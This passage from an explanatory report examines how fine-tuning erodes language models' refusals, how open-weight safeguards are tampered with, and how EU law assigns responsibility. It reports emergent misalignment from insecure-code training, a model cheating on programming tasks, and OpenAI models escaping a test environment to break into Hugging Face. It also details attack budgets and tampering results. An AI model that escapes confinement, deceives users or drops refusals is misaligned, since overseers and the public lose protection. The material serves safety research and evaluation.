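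They fine-tuned in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, a standard method that uses less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows attack success rates before and after training on Alpaca, averaged over two runs.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
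| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

With full fine-tuning, 100 harmless examples from Alpaca were enough to make both models answer most harmful requests, and examples from Dolly had a similar effect. Guo and colleagues also gave some copies of the models extra safety training first, until they refused every request in the test. Those perfect scores did not predict how the copies would behave after fine-tuning. After training on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama copy with 256 extra safety examples answered 85.7 per cent of the harmful requests, and the copy with about 10,000 answered 59.6 per cent.

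Full fine-tuning with these settings also damaged the models' knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama's score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples and to 28.0 per cent after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A company would probably notice that and choose gentler settings. The LoRA result is more worrying in practice because Llama still scored 65.3 per cent after 5,000 examples, so it looked almost as capable as before, but it answered 45 per cent of harmful requests.

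In *Safety Offset Learning*, published in October, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much less damage from ordinary data. In one experiment, they used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. An AI judge rated the harm in its answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, at 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.01 before training. In the September results, Guo and colleagues also found no loss in the two original models with LoRA and 100 examples, but their Llama copies with extra safety training did get worse, going from zero to 24.5 per cent (with 256 safety examples) and 11.0 per cent (with about 10,000). The method and the amount of training seem to explain much of the difference between the two papers' results.

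The October study mainly examined which harmless data are risky. The researchers reworded ordinary questions so that the model was inclined to refuse them, then paired them with their original, harmless answers. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 such examples and compared them with models fine-tuned on ordinary Alpaca data or on openly harmful data. Across three test sets, average harm scores were 1.00 to 1.69 with ordinary data, 1.92 to 2.82 with the reworded questions and 3.24 to 4.74 with harmful data. A content filter flagged none of the reworded examples.

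Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a model that learns to stop refusing harmless questions can also stop refusing harmful ones. The effect was weak when the model could learn a narrow exception instead. This matters for the homework tutor because companies often fine-tune a model when it is too cautious for their work. If the original model refuses to explain which cleaners are dangerous to mix, the company will want to train it on good answers to questions like that. The researchers built their examples to cause harm, so a real chemistry dataset might have a much smaller effect, but the company still has a specific reason to check.

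Models fine-tuned with LoRA still need the check. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, used LoRA to fine-tune four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, for 16 combinations of model and data. The average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16. Maths data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while Dolly data lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Programming data lowered it from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B, but by only 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B.

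Seth and colleagues make SafeTune, a tool for measuring and repairing this damage. They ran each combination only once, so small differences between their results may be noise. But a 64-point gap between two models trained on the same kind of data is hard to dismiss, and nobody could have predicted it from reading the training examples.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may be at work.

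A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and the first few words largely determine whether the rest will be a refusal. If fine-tuning teaches a model to begin every reply with the answer, it may never start a refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by making fine-tuned Llama models start with a refusal phrase, without changing their weights. The attack success rate fell from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the copy with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the copy with 10,000. The models could therefore still continue a refusal. The test doesn't show whether they could still distinguish requests they should refuse, since starting with an apology would also push a model towards refusing harmless ones.

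The researchers therefore looked at the second copy's internal activity just before it produced its first word. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing a harmful request still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew more and overtook it. They also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word in any model.

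Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to vocabulary in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They compared the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B with the version its developer had trained to be helpful and safe, and listed the 50 tokens (words or word fragments) whose probability had risen most in answers to harmful requests. The top ten included "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these 50 tokens more likely in the raw model cut its attack success rate from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, whereas boosting random tokens gave a rate of 35 per cent. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5 per cent, so the raw model evidently had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

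Safety may also depend on a small part of the weights. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's refusals are to small changes in different directions. If the weights move a short distance α in some direction, the change in refusal behaviour is roughly

½ × λ × α²

where λ is the sharpness in that direction. In the original Llama, the sharpest directions accounted for 49 per cent of the sharpness they measured for refusals, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. After 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness for refusals in one part of the last layer had grown 11.2 times in a copy with extra safety training. For science questions, in a copy trained on science, it had grown only 1.2 times. By the formula, a small further change in the sharpest direction there would therefore disturb refusals about 11 times as much as before.

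This helps to explain why a model can lose its refusals faster than its knowledge, but it doesn't mean that safety is stored separately in the weights. Seth and colleagues cite research in which the weight changes for safety could not be cleanly separated from those for ability. If that is right, a repair aimed at the safety weights can also damage the model's knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about which fine-tuning examples make a model less safe. Each example pushes the weights in some direction, known as its gradient, and several researchers have blamed a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues used an existing method to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least, which should have been safe to train on if conflict were the whole explanation. The three Llama copies still answered 52.7, 54.2 and 54.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared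 with 76.2, 83.0 and 63.4 per cent after training on 100 random examples. With a second selection method, the figures were 61.8 to 70.6 per cent. Selection reduced the damage in most cases, but the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

The remaining damage seems to come from a more general drift in the model's weights. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful data and recorded which way its weights moved. When they later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights drifted steadily in the same direction. One possible reason is that harmful and harmless datasets both teach a model to answer whatever the user asks, which would fit the October findings about refusals.

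The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the weights' drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed. A company that tests halfway through training and finds little change could therefore badly misjudge the finished model.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) fine-tuned several models on programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. As Giordani (2025) describes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and disturbing answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*,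 gives the example of a model asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour spreads far beyond anything in the training data.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so practice at programming was not the cause. Training on insecure code also had little effect when the examples presented the code as serving an educational purpose.

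The second control matters because it suggests that the models learned from how the answer related to the request, as well as from the code itself. If a user asks for a login page and the assistant supplies one with a security flaw without mentioning it, the assistant has deceived the user. If the user had asked for a flawed page to show a class what to look for, the same code would be the right answer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication with GPT-4o that fits this interpretation. Of its six tests, the one for deception showed the largest increase in misalignment, 23.1 percentage points.

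A stated purpose in the training data can therefore change what a model learns, even if the model can't check whether the statement is true. A filter that scans only the code would give both datasets the same rating. A company that runs security courses might also delete remarks such as "this is for my students" to tidy up its data, and so turn honest lessons into examples of an assistant that harms its users. Such remarks are worth keeping, but the control covered only bad behaviour on unrelated questions, so it doesn't show that data with a stated purpose will leave refusals intact.

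Other models have shown much weaker effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* applied the insecure-code training to 12 open models. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one. Kaplan also describes a study by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, about ten times the rate of 0.07 per cent without it. The rate doubled when the questions asked for answers in a structured data format, which many business products use.

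Rates this low are also hard to measure. Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish 0.4 from 0.9 per cent reliably. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent, and the original evaluation used only eight questions. Results pooled over nine models can still be informative, but a company learns very little from asking its own model eight questions and seeing nothing wrong.

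In his own experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared each version with one trained only on correct advice. He tested, among other things, whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources or access than its task needed.

When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable as long as the model reasoned first. The score on the resources test was 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model scored 30.4 points lower and gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of new medical questions, compared with 2 per cent when it reasoned. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and later switches the reasoning off to save money could release a model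 that behaves quite differently from the one it tested.

Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified model's prompt, as if the model had written them itself. With reasoning on, the model gave no harmful answers to the new medical questions it answered. In this experiment, at least, the harmful habit came from changing the weights.

### How to retest

A company that fine-tunes a model is usually best placed to retest it, whatever its legal duties, because it has the new version and knows its intended use. General safety tests are a start, but they can miss problems that fine-tuning causes in the product's own field.

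Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent on general harmful requests, but from 8.3 per cent to zero on prompts designed to get it to break fair-lending rules. The share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected characteristic rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. The original model already did poorly on the fair-lending prompts, which is another reason to test it before fine-tuning.

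The homework company could proceed as follows.

1. Save the original model, or record its exact version if the developer hosts it, along with the system prompt and settings. Run every test on it twice and keep the answers. The difference between the two runs shows how much the scores vary by chance.
2. Choose several sets of harmful requests. After medical training, one of the models that Seth and colleagues tested refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in one set and 22.1 per cent in another. Include harmless questions that sound alarming, to catch a model that refuses too much.
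3. Write tests for the new domain with people who know it. For the tutor, chemistry teachers could supply questions that shade from homework into poisoning, and a school counsellor could supply messages from pupils in distress.
4. Decide how large a fall in each score would be unacceptable, before anyone sees the results.
5. Fine-tune the model and ask it the same questions, with the same judge and settings. If it can reason before answering, test it with reasoning on and off. If the product uses tools, include tasks that need them.
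6. Compare the results question by question. Read the answers that changed, because an average can hide a new failure that occurs in only one subject.
7. If a score has fallen too far, repair the model or train it again more gently. Then repeat all the tests, including those of how well it marks homework.

The company should save the original model's answers even if it rents a hosted model, because the developer may update the model without changing its name. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Without dated answers from the original, the company could blame its own training for a change the developer had made.

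The number of questions limits how small a change the company can detect. Kaplan's test with 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only falls of about 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so

questions needed = current questions × (current detectable fall ÷ desired detectable fall)²

To detect a fall of 5 points, the company would need about 170 to 760 questions, calculated as 35 × (11.1 ÷ 5)² and 35 × (23.3 ÷ 5)². In Kaplan's experiment, the AI judge caused little of the random error, so the company would gain more from adding questions than from improving the judge.

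If the scores fall, a second fine-tuned copy can help find the cause. Kaplan's models that learned only correct medical advice didn't become more self-interested, but they did refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning off. If he had compared the harmful-advice models only with the originals, he would have blamed the bad advice for damage that ordinary fine-tuning also causes. The homework company could train a copy on the same number of history answers. If that copy also refuses fewer harmful requests, the training settings are a more likely cause than the chemistry. The company should still base its decision to release the tutor on the comparison with the original model, since pupils will be exposed to the total change.

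### Compare the repairs

A company can try to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. The table shows what each method achieved in one setting, but the results come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Repair | Setting | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix refusals into the training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca | Share of answers with the worst harm score fell from 31.8% to about 20–22%; originally 5.5% | 250 to 1,000 extra examples |
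| Train on a few refusals afterwards | Llama and Qwen after 100 Alpaca examples | Attack success rate fell to 0% | 10 extra examples and a short training run |
| Constrain key tokens during training | Four models, with up to 10% harmful training data | Attack success rates of 5.75–9.27% on one test and 13.5–29.5% on another | The original model must run alongside the training |
| Restore some of the weights | Llama-3.2-3B after medical training | Refusals rose from 57.5% to 72.0%; originally 87.0% | 4.3 seconds, plus two reference models |
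| Fine-tune again with a safety constraint | Llama-3.1-8B on legal data | Average refusals rose from 51.9% to 93.6%; originally 80.3% | Hours of training, plus the original training data |

Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data is the simplest fix, and it works even when a developer hosts the model and customers can only upload examples. But when Qi and colleagues tried it with Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples did no better than 250, and the model never returned to its original level of safety.

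Guo and colleagues got better results by adding a few refusals after fine-tuning. Fifty examples were enough to restore safety even after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Most of the repaired models kept their other abilities, though two of eight lost more than 10 points on a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts. A model that refused everything would also have an attack success rate of zero, and the researchers' multiple-choice ability tests wouldn't reveal the problem. The homework company would need to test the model on its harmless but alarming-sounding questions to find out.

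The token method by Wang, Shi and colleagues keeps the model's confidence in the most safety-related tokens close to the original's while leaving other tokens free to change. The researchers found that the model learned its new task about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. The method also still worked when the training data included some harmful examples, which would help a company that can't read all the data it collects from customers. On the harder of the two tests, though, the models still answered between about one in seven and three in ten harmful requests.

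The quickest repairs edit the weights directly. In the simplest version, a company takes a copy of the model with extra safety training, subtracts the original weights from it, and adds a fraction α of the difference to the fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safer weights − original weights)

The repair is sensitive to the choice of α. Seth and colleagues tried it on a clinical assistant they had trained on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. With α at 0.2, refusals rose from 57.5 to 72.0 per cent and the score on a medical exam stayed at about 50 per cent. At full strength, refusals fell to 13.5 per cent and the exam score to 20.7 per cent, so the repair did more damage than the fine-tuning. A more selective method, which edits only some layers, gave the result in the table and left the exam score slightly higher than before the repair. Because an edit takes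 seconds, a company can try many values of α, as long as it tests each one properly.

Fine-tuning again with a safety constraint takes hours and requires the training data. Some methods of this kind were among the best in the comparison by Seth and colleagues, but several barely improved on unprotected fine-tuning. Some repairs also raised refusals far above the original model's level. One raised the refusal rate of a model fine-tuned on programming from 13.6 to 99.1 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for the original. The model may have become safer or too quick to refuse, and Seth and colleagues warn that their average doesn't distinguish between the two. After another repair, a model solved no problems on a test of school mathematics.

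A company that controls its own training could start with LoRA, few passes through the data and some refusals mixed in, then try a quick edit if the retest still shows a loss. It should repeat the tests on the product as people will use it. Kaplan describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become broadly misaligned. After further safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent.

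The lending model shows that a repair can raise a model's general safety score yet leave it less safe than the original in its intended use. Seth and colleagues restored some of the model's weights and then adjusted its internal activity while it ran. The repaired model refused 97.5 per cent of general harmful requests, compared with 91.5 per cent for the original, and its loan assessments also improved. But 83.3 per cent of its answers to the fair-lending prompts still relied on a protected characteristic, compared with 66.7 per cent before fine-tuning. A lender that looked only at the general score would have concluded that the repaired model was safer than the original.

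## Plan for changes to open-weight models

The lender could at least test its repaired model, because it knew what it had changed. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't test other people's versions, because anyone can download the weights and train them further without telling anyone.

The developer also can't monitor other people's copies, ban their users or recall the model. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker who benefits from the flaw will keep the old one. If the developer also runs the model on its own servers, it has these powers there, but a banned user can download the weights and carry on using the model.

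### Replace the intended use with a budget

A safety claim about a hosted product can specify the configuration, users, task and oversight. Once the weights are public, strangers choose all four and can change the model as well. The developer can still make a claim about what people are able to turn the model into:

harm(M′) ≤ H for every M′ that costs at most B to make from M

Here M′ is a modified version of the model M, H is the most harm the developer considers acceptable, and B is the adversary's budget of money, computing, data, skill and time. For example, a developer might claim that five machine-learning engineers with $1 million and six months could not turn its model into one that gives a novice significant help in making a known biological weapon. A red team can test that claim, and a critic can argue that the budget is too small.

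The right budget is probably larger than a typical attacker's, because one group can pay for a modification and share the result. If a group spends $500,000 and 10,000 people download its version, that is $50 per person, and none of them needs to know how to train a model. Modifications also get cheaper over time. If the cost halves every year, a modification that costs $1 million today will cost $125,000 in three years. A developer that hosts its model can test it again later and withdraw it, but one that publishes the weights can't take them back, so it has to choose a budget that will still be realistic years later.

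Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that modified, "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available. Some have respectable purposes. One of their examples is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that the search company Perplexity retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. It is much harder to find out how many people use such versions to cause harm. Developers' misuse reports tend to mention local models only when the same people also used a hosted one, as with the surveillance platform in Mali, and download counts don't show what people did with the files.

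### Measure the worst case before release

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune that model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also examines whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Developers of open models commonly report how often a model refuses harmful requests, but those figures describe only the version they release.

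Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained the model as such an adversary might, first to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability.

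The biology version scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold, on one of four in-house tests and lower on the other three. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Training for hacking made little difference. None of the models could break through the simulated networks without hints, and many of their failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

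Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They point out that a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably hesitate to do so on a live system, where somebody could notice.

The study was unusually thorough for its time, but its conclusion applies only to gpt-oss. In July 2026, UK and US government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attempt a long simulated network attack without first retraining it. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

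#### What "no worse than what is available" assumes

OpenAI found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Such a result is a good reason to release a model, because withholding it prevents little harm if attackers can download something equally dangerous. But the argument depends on what the developer compares and when.

The comparison should treat every model the same way. OpenAI retrained only its own model, so it underestimated what attackers could do with the others. This error made gpt-oss look worse relative to them, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. A developer that retrained its rivals' models but not its own would make the opposite error. Wallace and colleagues also concede that test scores leave out other differences between models, such as how easy they are to fine-tune and run. A model that is no more capable than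 its rivals but runs on a cheap computer could still give more people access to a dangerous ability.

The argument also assumes that the present level of risk is acceptable. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 2 points higher than the best one available, each increase looks marginal, but together they raise the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. For example, a developer could set a fixed limit that no release may exceed, whatever its rivals have released.

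### Leave dangerous knowledge out of training

Retraining can easily remove a model's refusals because the model still contains the knowledge behind them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out. They removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They tested the models on related but fairly harmless facts as a safe substitute for weapons knowledge.

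Their filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then separate the risky flagged documents from ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

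The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on the harder of the two biology tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps (weight updates) on about 300 million tokens of text. Filtering withstood this far better than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful topics, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

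Whether 10,000 steps is enough depends on how much they cost. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor per hour, so an attacker could easily afford ten times as much. The data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of documents that, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to produce, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good material. But this protection could disappear once somebody publishes a suitable dataset, since datasets are as easy to share as modified models.

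A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. They point out that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. This is a fair reply if the passage contains the whole answer, but a weaker one if the person needs help to understand it or combine it with other sources.

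Filtering works less well against harmful tendencies than against specific knowledge. A precise fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, but a model can learn to be abusive from almost any part of the internet. The experiments also used small models, far less capable than today's best, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology.

Halving a model's biology training data may reduce its biology ability much less than removing that data would. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's o4-mini has similar general ability but was trained without those cuts. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests.

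#### Moonshot's test on a large model

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a similar approach to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with more training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. For the open release, it removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

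Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. The model had three attempts to write a working attack on each flaw. The scores come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
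| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Few developers publish a comparison with and without a safeguard, and this one shows that the removal had a real effect. But the effect was small compared with the gain from the rest of the new training, and the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

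The removal may force an attacker to make about one extra attempt. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would succeed about 42 per cent of the time on each attempt, solving 89 per cent of the tasks in four attempts and 94 per cent in five. Real tasks vary, and some may be beyond the released model however often it tries, so this estimate probably understates the benefit of the removal. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how cheaply somebody could train the missing skill back in.

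This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot started filtering much later in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already learned from unfiltered data. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than virology, because attackers exploit memory errors with much the same knowledge that good programmers need to avoid them.

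Moonshot doesn't want open models to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it defends the release of K3.1 Pro by saying that the model is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a closed model's developer can filter requests and ban accounts, so a weaker model without those controls may still be more useful to a criminal. Moonshot also argues that open models help people check old code that rarely gets a security review, which is a real benefit of the same hacking ability.

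### Make refusals hard to train away

A third approach is to leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals survive later training. For example, a developer can simulate attacks during safety training and adjust the weights until the refusals withstand them. Papers proposing such methods often report that the refusals survive thousands or even tens of thousands of further training steps.

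Tests by outside teams have been much less encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best defences last only several hundred steps in such tests. One reason for the difference is that each paper uses its own attacks and measures. A defence can do well against the attacks its designers trained it to resist and fail against a slightly different one.

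Hossain and colleagues therefore tested 21 open-weight models in the same way, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They used nine tampering attacks and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. An automated judge scored the modified models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the models complied. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, since a badly damaged model could agree to everything and still be useless to an attacker.

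At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. Some defences might still increase the number of attacks or settings an attacker has to try, which could deter an impatient amateur. But 40 settings is few to try, and once one group finds a setting that works, it can publish the result. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, add that two of these defences assume an attacker must fine-tune the model to teach it harmful behaviour, and that they often fail because the model already has the knowledge.

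Developers should still train open models to refuse. A school that runs an unmodified copy needs those refusals as much as it would with a hosted model. But the evidence so far does not justify relying on them in a safety claim about people willing to change the weights.

### The dispute over open weights

The argument over whether to allow powerful open models became much more urgent in July 2026. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from an offline test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not told the models to do this and did not know about it for several days.

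On 24 July, many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. The first signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta; OpenAI and Google signed later. Three days after the letter, Nvidia and dozens of others announced an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyber defence. Anthropic joined neither effort. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban but called for government testing of all models above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release.

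Hugging Face's experience is a strong argument for openness. The company said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, because a closed model had refused to help. Verified access might have solved this problem, but only if Hugging Face had received approval before the attack. A defender who already has the weights can use the model in an emergency without asking permission or sending details of its weaknesses to another company.

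Open weights also let people study a model's internals and modify them. The fine-tuning experiments by Guo and colleagues and the tests in *TamperBench* required this access. A clinic can keep a tested version for as long as it likes and process patients' records on its own machines. Competition is another benefit. If only a few companies control the best models, they can raise prices, change the rules or cut off a customer, and a government can put pressure on all of them at once. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes such pressure easy to imagine.

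One argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo the release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI estimated open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If that gap holds, an ability like the one OpenAI's models used against Hugging Face could be free to download within a year. Amodei particularly worries that attackers have a structural advantage in cyber and biological attacks. A software company can use the same model to find and fix flaws in its products, even though many customers will install the fixes late, but there is no equally quick fix for a new biological virus.

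Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones. The models that carried out the attack on Hugging Face were closed, so the attack doesn't show that closed models are safer.

For most abilities, the benefits of openness look greater than the risks, because the harm is limited and other safeguards exist. The case for withholding weights is strongest for the few abilities that could be used to kill many people and that defenders can't counter quickly. Testing models before release, as Amodei proposes, is a sensible way to identify those abilities, but using the same test for every model would be unfair. A closed model can reasonably be tested with its filters on, as long as its developer keeps the weights secure. An open model has to pass after a capable team has removed its refusals and trained it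 to do harm. A government that runs such tests could also block a release for political reasons, so the criteria should be public and developers should be able to appeal.

### Questions to settle before release

A developer should answer these questions in writing while it can still decide to keep the weights private.

- Which harms are serious enough that the safety claim must hold for every affordable modification? For the others, such as wrong medicine doses, the developer can publish test results and leave each deployer to test its own version.
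- How large is the adversary's budget, in money, computing, data, skill and time? Does it allow for falling prices and for groups that share their work?
- Has a team with at least that budget attacked the model? The team should include outsiders and should combine methods, for example by fine-tuning the model and also giving it documents and tools.
- If the developer argues that the release adds little risk, which models did it compare, on what date, and did they all get the same treatment? What absolute limit applies?
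- If the developer left knowledge out, at what stage of training did it do so, and what would it cost somebody to put the knowledge back?
- Which result would stop the release? The developer should decide this before it sees the scores.
- What could the developer learn by hosting the model first? When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October, it planned to publish the weights within twelve days. A longer period would give outside testers more time to find problems while the developer could still withdraw the model.
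- Who needs a warning in advance? If the model is good at finding software flaws, the maintainers of widely used programs could use it to find and fix their own before everyone else gets a copy.

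## Decide who is responsible after a change of purpose

When a model harms someone in a use its developer never intended, both the developer and the deployer can deny responsibility, since the developer didn't choose the use and the deployer didn't train the model. The EU's AI Act has unusually detailed rules that assign responsibility in advance. They fit general-purpose models awkwardly because lawmakers first wrote the Act around intended purposes and then had to extend it to models without one.

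### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act placed most duties on systems intended for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants. The developer of a general-purpose model could have almost no duties, because it had not intended any of those uses. A compromise text from late 2021 would have confirmed this. By December 2022, EU governments had changed their position and wanted to extend high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the models themselves.

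Technology companies and their trade groups wanted the duties to fall on whoever puts a model to a particular use. They argued that a developer can't foresee the thousands of products built on its model, while a company that builds a recruitment tool knows who will apply and what harm a wrong rejection can do. France, Germany and Italy made a similar case in November 2023, when they proposed regulating applications and leaving models to codes of conduct.

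Critics replied that deployers can't inspect the training data or repair the model, and that developers would use contracts to push the legal risk onto smaller customers. Hacker and Holweg make the economic version of this argument in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They argue that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and that one developer can often fix at the source a problem that many deployers would otherwise each have to fix.

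The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both end uses and the developers of the underlying models. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes this as a shift from earlier drafts, which focused on end uses.

### The duties and their dates

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. Duties on systems depend on how people will use them, but duties on general-purpose models apply "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The Act uses the term "provider" for whoever is legally responsible for a model or system.

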